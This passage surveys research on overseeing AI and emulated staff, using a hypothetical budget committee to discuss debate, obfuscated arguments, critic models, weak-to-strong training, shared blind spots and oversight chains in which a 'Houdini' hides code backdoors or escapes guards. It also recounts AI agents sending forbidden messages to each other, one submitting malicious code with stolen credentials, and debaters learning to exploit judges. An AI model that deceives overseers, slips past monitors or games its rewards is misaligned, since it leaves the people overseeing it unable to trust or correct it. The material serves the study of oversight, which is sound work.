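A single investigator covering both sides has a worse incentive. If she looks at one side only, she finds evidence and changes the budget with probability x. If she looks at both, the budget changes only when she finds evidence on exactly one side, which has probability 2x(1 − x), because two opposite findings cancel out. Looking at the second side therefore raises her chance of being paid by only x(1 − 2x), and she needs

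w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x))

Suppose investigating one side of a case costs $10,000 and finds evidence 30 per cent of the time. Each of two advocates must be paid about $47,600 per win, so the committee pays an average of $20,000 a case, which just covers the cost of both searches. A single investigator who searches both sides must be paid about $83,300 each time her evidence changes the decision, an average of $35,000 a case. If each search succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the advocates still cost $20,000 a case, but the single investigator costs $110,000. At 50 per cent or above, no payment of this kind will make her investigate both sides. The case for advocates therefore gets stronger as investigators get better, which matters if the committee hires emulated staff for their skill.

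The weakness is the same as with Tirole's rewards for proof. An advocate who earns $47,600 per win has a strong reason to slant a forecast that no member can check.

Beniers and colleagues also find a problem with timing. Once the hospitals' advocate has found evidence, the flood advocate can at best restore the existing budget, so a reward only for winning outright gives her no reason to continue. If the committee also pays her for a draw, she may collect the reward without doing anything. They show that the committee can avoid overpaying by having the flood advocate start after her opponent has finished and basing her reward on what the opponent found. They compare this with European budgets, in which spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The committee must accept either delay or less investigation. Emulated advocates would shorten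 the delay, but the committee members would still have to hear both sides at their own pace.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar contest for people who must judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The paper proposes training the systems on this zero-sum game, in the hope that it rewards honest argument.

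Their main theoretical result compares two classes of question. If the answer to a question in the class NP is yes, someone who knows this can prove it with evidence that a judge can check quickly. An example is whether some of the payments on a list add up to exactly $1 million, because the judge can add up the payments she is shown. The class PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is larger, contains every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomical time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A proof would seem to need a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, which would make it too long for anyone to read.

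In a debate, one side names a winning move, the other names the best reply, and they alternate until the game ends. The judge follows this one game and only has to recognise who won. Irving and colleagues show that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who only checks a proof is limited to NP.

If the director's forecast depends on a million small steps, the committee's hydrologist could split it into ten parts, have the director state the result of each, then pick the part she thinks is wrong and split that into ten. After six rounds the dispute would be about a single step, perhaps whether somebody copied a gauge reading correctly, and the members could judge that. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect. For essentially the same class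 of questions, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so squaring the size doubles the reading. That would be a great help to members with four hours a week.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by two competing systems. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. However, the systems could only show the judge real pixels, while an emulated hydrologist could make false claims.

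The theorem assumes perfect play, which could require an honest debater to have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with "doubly-efficient" debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest side in this version needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest side gains no advantage from using exponentially more.

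A further difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater could break an easy question into many smaller claims that are hard to judge, so that her opponent cannot find the flaw even if he knows there is one. The splitting method then fails because it relies on the opponent choosing the faulty part. Suppose the director supports her forecast with 200 claims, all of which must be true. The committee's hydrologist is sure the conclusion is wrong, but every claim looks fine to her. If she has to attack one, she will probably pick a sound one and lose.

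In prover-estimator debate, the opponent (the estimator) instead gives each claim a probability. The person making the argument (the prover) then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. The hydrologist might give each of the 200 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is only about 13 per cent, so the members have good reason to reject the argument even though nobody has found its flaw.

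However, those estimates would also defeat the director if all 200 claims were true. The method therefore needs an assumption called stability, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover's wrong argument without it. A committee using the method might reject some sound transfers because their justification was long and sensitive to small errors. Outside an emergency, that is usually less harmful than approving a bad transfer.

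### What happened when people judged debates

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters usually choose the answer, so the adviser often argues for something false.

The early results on debate depended on what the judge could see, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no gain from short debates about reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge. They found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, who did better still when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to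 subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

Elasky and colleagues take this contrast to suggest that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. A budget committee has trouble with both. Its members are allowed to read the whole record but have time for only a fraction of it, so a rival who points them to page 312 helps. With the river model, they have trouble understanding what is on the page.

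*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims after a debate or a consultancy with a single adviser. Debate produced more accurate judgements and helped people with mainstream views most. An adviser who disagreed with the judge's first opinion lowered overall accuracy from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent, and from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent among mainstream judges. When the adviser agreed, overall accuracy barely changed.

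Carro and colleagues ran the newest and largest of these human studies, with 507 participants in five conditions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and had two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

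Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant gain, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The debate figures match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. These judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9 per cent of the time. So there is good evidence that debate moved judges towards the truth, but not that it made them reliable. The consultancy result is a poor guide to a committee's own staff, because the adviser argued for the false statement as readily as the true one.

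Carro and colleagues also found that combining the judges' answers after debate by majority vote gave an accuracy of 62.5 per cent, while weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. The nine committee members might therefore do best to hear both hydrologists, vote without conferring and record how sure they are.

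AI models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the drop was not statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A committee that used a cheap AI model as the judge to save time could therefore lose accuracy overall.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, and a critic, which is free to agree or disagree, comments on the answer before a weaker model judges whether it is right. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped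 when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where it failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are not enough to establish a general rule.

The condition about checking is the hardest for a committee to meet. Elasky's judges could test a critic's example against the problem, but committee members cannot rerun a river model. They could still require rival staffs to raise objections that a layperson can check, such as a broken gauge or a past winter that the model gets badly wrong. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals after the first critique had no measurable effect. The director's office already argues for its own transfers, so one good critique from a single critical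 staff may provide most of the benefit of a full contest.

Contests may also get worse as the staffs gain practice. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Two staffs who appear before the same nine members every week, and earn more when they win, could learn to do the same. However, Carro and colleagues also report that in 2026 Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that training AI systems through debate makes them less likely to game their rewards than a standard method does.

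### Two staffs with the same blind spot

In the earlier one-staff example, staff looked properly in 90 per cent of cases and recognised 80 per cent of violations when they did, so the committee caught 72 per cent. Suppose the committee has two such staffs and counts a violation as caught if either reports it. If the staffs fail independently, both miss 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 per cent, of violations, so together they catch about 92 per cent.

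Now suppose that both are blind to the same 20 per cent of violations. Each still catches 72 per cent overall, so it must catch 90 per cent of the violations it is able to see. Together they catch

0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) = 79 per cent

More staffs with the same blind spot cannot raise this above 80 per cent:

| Number of staffs | Independent failures | Same 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
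| 2 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 80.0% |

If the blind spot is the 20 per cent of violations that even faithful staff fail to recognise, a second staff with the same skills and separate loyalties protects the committee almost completely against dishonesty but doesn't help it catch those violations. Rivalry also makes bribery more expensive. If both staffs find the director's damaging message, she has to bribe both out of the $50,000 that hiding it is worth to her. The committee can then deter her by offering each staff a little over $15,000 for the message, instead of the $30,000 that one staff required.

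These figures also take it for granted that the committee acts on every charge. Suppose, as before, that 20 of every 1,000 transfers are violations, and that each staff independently accuses officials over 1 per cent of the 980 sound ones. Two staffs then agree on about ten true charges and almost no false ones. They disagree about another 27 transfers, of which eight are violations, and the members have to settle those:

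| Arrangement | Violations caught, of 20 | Sound transfers condemned, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One staff, committee upholds every charge | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Two staffs, committee upholds every charge | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| Two staffs, members settle disputes with 58% accuracy | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Two staffs, members settle disputes with 75% accuracy | 16.4 | 4.9 |
| Two staffs, members settle disputes with 90% accuracy | 17.6 | 2.0 |

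The 58 per cent is the rounded accuracy of the human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. It is only a stand-in, because those judges were considering quite different questions. But if members were no more accurate than that, two staffs would be barely better than one. The value of a second staff depends on how well laypeople can settle the disputes.

If both staffs examined all 500 transfers a week, they would disagree about fourteen of them. A member with four hours could spend 17 minutes on each dispute, compared with five minutes on each of fifty recommendations, and accept the cases where the staffs agreed. But if the staffs shared a blind spot, they would agree most reliably on the cases that both got wrong.

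### Choosing the two sides

Taking both staffs from one lineage would be an easy mistake. Copies can argue against each other well, as the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 did, but they would tend to overlook the same things. They may also agree too readily. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were the same model, judges who held the correct view in a minority gave it up 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges who held the wrong view in a minority corrected it only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of mixed models and backgrounds, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. These judges were AI models with beliefs planted in their instructions, so emulations might behave differently, but the result favours mixing lineages.

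Staffs from different lineages can still share blind spots. If both hydrologists learned from the same textbooks and rely on river data that the director's office collected, a fault in the data will mislead both. The committee could have one staff work only from the office's record and the other only from independent sources, such as the towns' gauges and insurance claims. Each staff would know less, but the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

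The members also have to decide whether a staff must always oppose its rival. If the rival hydrologist has to attack every recommendation, the members will learn nothing from the mere fact that she objects. If she is free to agree, as the critics in Elasky's experiments were, her disagreement is a sign that the recommendation may be wrong. But she might then agree out of laziness or friendship, so the committee would need to reward her for exposing errors.

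Letting the parties on the committee choose the two staffs, though the obvious approach, has the same weakness as joint inspection teams, because no party has a reason to pick a staff that would expose a transfer benefiting them all.

Even staffs that come from different lineages and serve different parties can have a common interest. Suppose a serious scandal in the budget office would lead voters to bar emulations from government. Every emulated analyst on either staff would lose her job, and perhaps the hardware she runs on. If the director has been running secret copies of herself, nobody on either staff wants that known, so Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure fails in the case where the committee most needs it. The two staffs could compete fiercely over river forecasts and still stay silent about the copies without ever discussing it.

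A higher reward for exposure might not overcome this, because it would have to exceed what each analyst expects to lose. The committee would do better to give one side to people who would gain from bad news about the office, such as the river towns or an audit body run by biological people with AI assistants. They would exaggerate the office's faults, but the director is well able to answer them. They would also be slower than emulated staff, but a ten-day delay on large transfers would give them time to examine each one.

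## Experiments with AI assistants that help people check stronger systems

Nobody can test emulated staff yet, but researchers have tested AI assistants that help people judge work they could not judge alone. In most of these experiments, a single assistant helps the person judging, as a committee's staff would, and no rival assistant argues the other side. The flood case left open whether a biological hydrologist with an AI assistant can properly check in an afternoon what would have taken her several days to work out, and the results bear on that question.

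### Between laypeople and experts

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise AI models reliably with methods that still work once the models reach broadly human-level performance. This is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether the supervision succeeded if nobody can judge the models' work. Bowman and colleagues avoid this problem with "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to get the best answers they can without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

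Their own trial was small and simplified. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant, and an answer key took the place of the experts. Five worked on exam questions in specialised subjects. The other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, though reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
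|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The story task most resembles the hydrologist's afternoon. The assistant closed 63 per cent of the gap between rushed readers and people with all the time they needed. On the exam questions, where people lacked knowledge, it closed 55 per cent. Readers often asked the assistant to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked it up in the story. Exam takers had no text to check, so some restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. A committee could do the same with emulated staff by asking one fresh copy of the hydrologist whether a 2 per cent flood risk is reasonable and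 another whether 10 per cent is.

The experiment makes the method look a little better than it is. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, and a committee would rarely get such feedback. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone. More worryingly, people's confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent with the assistant's help, while their accuracy rose only from 57 to 75 per cent. The group vote had the maximum possible confidence on 84 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

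### Assistants that list faults

An assistant can also criticise an answer without offering one of its own. In the experiments in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people saw a set of critiques written by a model and wrote their own. They found more errors with this help. Most of the additional errors were minor, though a few were major or critical. The model could be useful even if some of its critiques were invalid, but too many invalid ones would waste people's time.

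In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code written by other models. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by removing false reports.

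Filtering objections takes time and someone who can tell real faults from invented ones. Suppose an AI assistant lists twenty objections to the director's forecast, four of them real, and the hydrologist needs half an hour to check each. She would spend ten hours, eight of them on unfounded objections. That is half the 20 hours she would need to examine the record herself, but more than the six in which emulated staff could have delivered a recommendation. If the assistant raised only ten objections, including the same four real ones, she would finish in five hours. For a committee short of time, an assistant that raises few false problems may be more useful than one that finds every real one. Members without a hydrologist could not filter the list at all, and the director could fairly complain about having to answer sixteen unfounded objections.

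### When the advice is wrong

Later studies have examined when people should follow an assistant and what makes them follow it too readily. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

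People were still useful where the system was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. Handing only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

A committee could divide its own work in the same way. If its staff flagged the same proportion of the fifty weekly recommendations as doubtful, the members would have about seven to examine. Each member could spend 34 minutes on each of those, instead of five minutes on each of the fifty. To measure confidence as Jain and colleagues did, the committee could run fresh copies of the emulated hydrologist and count how many reached the same answer. At the memo's prices, fifty copies working 20 hours each would cost $8 million per case, and five copies would cost $800,000. Asking her how sure she was would cost nothing, but the members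 would have to trust her answer.

Jain and colleagues also tested ten kinds of help for the people who rated the doubtful sentences. Raters relied too much on the system when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the system was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. This suggests that the staff's four pages in the flood case should begin with gauge readings and past floods and end with the recommendation. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to reach their own decision before seeing it, a rule a committee could easily adopt.

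As raters gained practice, however, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse. Members who serve for years might likewise outgrow an arrangement that suited them at first. They would also find it harder to use evidence about a river model than to check a sentence against a web page.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar division of labour on a wider range of questions, with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The best combination of people and model was right 69.3 per cent of the time, barely more than the 68.9 per cent the model achieved alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect division of the work would have reached only about 78 per cent. The model's confidence was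 much the same whether it was right or wrong, so it did not show which questions to give to people.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the two answers the model rated most likely, with explanations, for the 191 questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 37.7. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

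In another test, the model split each question into smaller parts and people answered the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on a set of very hard exam questions, but did not raise it on the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the speaker was being deceptive. A committee that divided the director's forecast into steps and checked each might have the same trouble, because every reading could be correct even if she had chosen the readings dishonestly.

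None of these studies shows how often a committee would accept wrong advice, because the rate depends on the task, the form of the advice and the people. But the studies suggest that members would follow a mistaken recommendation more often than they expected to, especially one with a confident explanation.

### Teaching a system that knows more than its teacher

The assistants in those experiments came ready-made. An overseer might also have to train one, which means teaching something more capable than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small AI model in the place of the human teacher. Their method has three steps:

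1. Train a weak model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its labels contain mistakes.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak teacher − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

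If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the strong model with the weak teacher 75 and the strong model with correct answers 90, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A model that merely copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover none of it. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced its confidence in its own predictions. The method did much worse at training models to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and no version worked well in every setting.

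Later work has mostly explored the limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, in image-recognition models, the share recovered falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student widens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds and traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher must generalise well and its confidence must match its accuracy, and too much training makes the student absorb the teacher's errors. The three-step design has become standard, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same measure.

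A committee would face a version of this problem when it told emulated staff what it wanted. Suppose the members mark a hundred old transfers as acceptable or unacceptable and get some wrong by their own standards. Ideally, the hydrologist would work out the standard they intended and apply it better than they had. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models may have been poor at imitating a weak model's particular mistakes, whereas a future system may predict human behaviour well enough to copy its supervisors' errors. Their models had also learned from text by capable people, and knowledge beyond human ability might be harder to draw out.

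The danger of imitation looks greater with emulated staff, who are similar enough to humans to guess what nine legislators would like to hear. The other reason matters less, because an emulated hydrologist has a human hydrologist's skills and already knows how to use them.

### How alike the checker and the checked are

A teacher model helps its student more when the two make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated weak-to-strong training with twelve pairs of models on fifteen tasks. On average, the students recovered just under half of the gap. They gained most on tasks where they and their teachers initially made different errors, which suggests that the teachers passed on knowledge the students lacked.

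Goel and colleagues needed a way to measure how alike two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two very accurate models agree most of the time even if their rare errors have nothing in common. Their measure compares observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, the calculation is simple enough to apply to the two rival staffs, each of which caught 72 per cent of violations. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60 per cent, of violations. With the same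 20 per cent blind spot they agree on about 86 per cent, so their similarity is

(0.856 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.64

A committee could calculate this for any pair of candidates by giving both the same past cases with known outcomes, and prefer pairs with lower scores.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity between models affects how they judge each other. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, and nine models mark the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after controlling for the models' actual accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 per cent to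 41.

A hydrologist from the director's university might therefore overrate her forecast, even with no loyalty to her, because the same reasoning looks sound to both of them. A ban on shared lineage would not prevent this. Humans show a related bias. Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters preferred candidates with knowledge and skills like their own.

They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and its results are correlations, so they do not prove that similarity caused the high marks. If emulations followed the same pattern, a country that hired only the best experts might end up with staff who all missed the same things. But nobody knows whether emulations would follow it, because the cause is unclear and could be how companies train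 AI models.

An AI assistant might help overseers avoid shared mistakes, since it isn't a copy of anybody. Xu and colleagues found that people and the AI model in their study tended to fail on different kinds of task. But this difference may shrink, since Goel and colleagues mention earlier work in which image-recognition models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

### Chains of overseers

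If the gap between members and officials is too wide for one assistant, a committee could try to bridge it in stages. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examine when this works. They treat oversight as a contest between a "guard" and a usually stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and rate both on the Elo scale that chess players use. A guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

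p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A guard 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. These ratings measure skill at a particular contest, not general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that skill stays at its minimum until general ability reaches some level, then rises in a straight line until the player has nothing left to learn, as can happen in noughts and crosses. They took general ability from a public leaderboard and had models of different strengths play four games. The table gives the guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability and the guard's side uses the best number of stages.

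| Game | What the guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group by talking | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate figure is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would score 50 per cent. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the guard and did little for the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, because abler models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding a working one.

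In a chain, a trusted guard checks a system slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the guard for a still stronger one. Every stage must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first guard in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point of skill to either side. Let a be the guard's advantage over an opponent of equal ability. With n equal stages, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

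[1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

| Stages | Checking is easier than hiding (a = 400) | Evenly matched (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23.0% | under 0.01% |

When checking is easier than hiding, adding stages helps until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. When the two are evenly matched, or hiding is easier, a single stage is best but still very unlikely to work. Bostrom's hierarchy of ever less clever supervisors resembles such a chain in reverse, and by this reasoning it would work only if disloyalty were much easier to spot than to conceal at every level.

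A committee's chain might run from the members to a biological analyst, then to a biological hydrologist with AI tools, and finally to the emulated hydrologist. But the model measures differences in general ability, and an emulated official running at five times human speed isn't five times as intelligent. She differs from the members mostly in training and time, so a long chain of increasingly intelligent checkers would address the wrong gap. The lesson about choosing checks applies better to committees. Comparing two saved states is easier than passing one off as the other, and testing a forecast against past winters is easier than faking a good record. Committees should base their oversight on tasks like these wherever they can.

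Engels and colleagues also consider a chain that has to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure and attempts come every five years, there is an even chance of failure within about 33 years. A parliament can dismiss bad staff and start again, so its failures need not be permanent if it notices them.

The success rates are rough, and they are already dated because the models are from early 2025 or before. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple, that they prompted the models to be deceptive, and that their calculation treats the stages as independent. Real stages might not be independent, because overseers with the same training can share a blind spot.

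### Three people and 70,000 messages

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to do roughly the work of a budget committee's staff, with help from AI. OpenAI had discovered that its AI agents had been sending one another messages they were not supposed to send, and it invited outsiders to study the record. Two researchers from the non-profit METR, including Cotra, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they read the record.

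The record held more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often managing layers of other agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read themselves. The investigators received the computing for this work free, but it was worth roughly $400,000. At the memo's prices, that would buy 50 hours of one emulated analyst's time.

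The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take one person more than 33 hours to read at thirty pages an hour. The investigators often found the analysis hard to follow, with the important points poorly highlighted. They checked samples by hand, but passages made little sense without the surrounding pages, so they had to defer substantially to the agents.

Wijk and colleagues caught some of the agents' mistakes late. One agent had left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors. But nobody could have finished the job by hand in the time available.

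The summaries also tended to favour whoever had written the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to another company's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The summary never plainly described this as deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the conduct sound worse than it was. This is the best evidence so far that reading someone's account of their own conduct can make the reader more inclined to accept it. A committee's staff could be swayed in the same way, because they would read a record largely written by the director's office. But the evidence comes from one AI model, and emulated people might be more or less sceptical.

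GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. They needed a capable reader quickly and so, in the committee's terms, used staff from a lineage under suspicion. One investigator semi-seriously called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the agents would sabotage the work, but he doubts that this will stay true.

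They handled some questions better by narrowing them until a small sample could answer them. To find out whether the transcripts were nearly complete, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. A committee could use the same method to check whether an office had handed over its whole record, by picking payments at random from the bank's books and asking for the paperwork behind each one. The committee would need an outside source that the office doesn't control, but it wouldn't need to know any hydrology.

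### Putting the members to the test

A committee overseeing emulated officials could run a sandwiching experiment on itself. Sandwiching needs experts who can grade the results. An emulated official has roughly the skills of the person scanned, so biological experts of the same standard can judge her work if they have enough time. People overseeing an AI system beyond all human ability would have no such experts.

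It might select thirty transfers from before its members joined. The members would decide each one with their staff's help, in the few minutes or hours they would normally have. Independent hydrologists and budget experts would then study the same transfers for as long as they needed and grade the members' decisions. At 80 hours a transfer and $200 an hour, the grading would cost $480,000.

The committee could also have the staff give wrong advice on ten of the thirty cases, chosen by the experts. Members would know that some advice might be wrong, but not in which cases. If they followed the bad advice nine times out of ten, they would know that they were rubber-stamping. They could not learn this by testing the staff for honesty. They could then change the form of the advice and try again with new cases.

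Test results would probably look better than members' real performance, because members would be on their guard and the planted errors would be the kind that experts can invent and recognise. An analyst who had spent years learning what these nine people find convincing could mislead them in ways that no tester would think to try.

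## Who supplies the staff and who answers for the decision

Emulated staff depend on other people more than human staff do. Someone chooses whom to scan, owns the computers, pays for the electricity, hands over the records and can stop the software that runs them. A budget director who controlled any of these could influence an oversight committee's staff without bribing anybody. There are no emulated staff to study, but a US Senate committee's human staff once worked on computers belonging to the agency they were investigating.

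### The Senate's staff on the CIA's computers

In March 2009 the Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to review the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Its chairman, Dianne Feinstein, later gave the committee's account in a speech to the Senate, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein 2014). The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as in earlier investigations. The CIA offered instead to let committee staff read them in a secure building it leased in Virginia. The committee agreed, on condition that the CIA provide a stand-alone computer system with a separate drive for the committee, which no CIA employees except technicians could access.

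CIA contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before releasing it. The pages came without an index, so the committee's staff asked for a search tool, which the CIA also supplied. In 2010 the staff noticed they could no longer open some documents they had already received, about 920 by Feinstein's count. She said CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, then blamed the White House, which denied giving any such order. The CIA eventually apologised.

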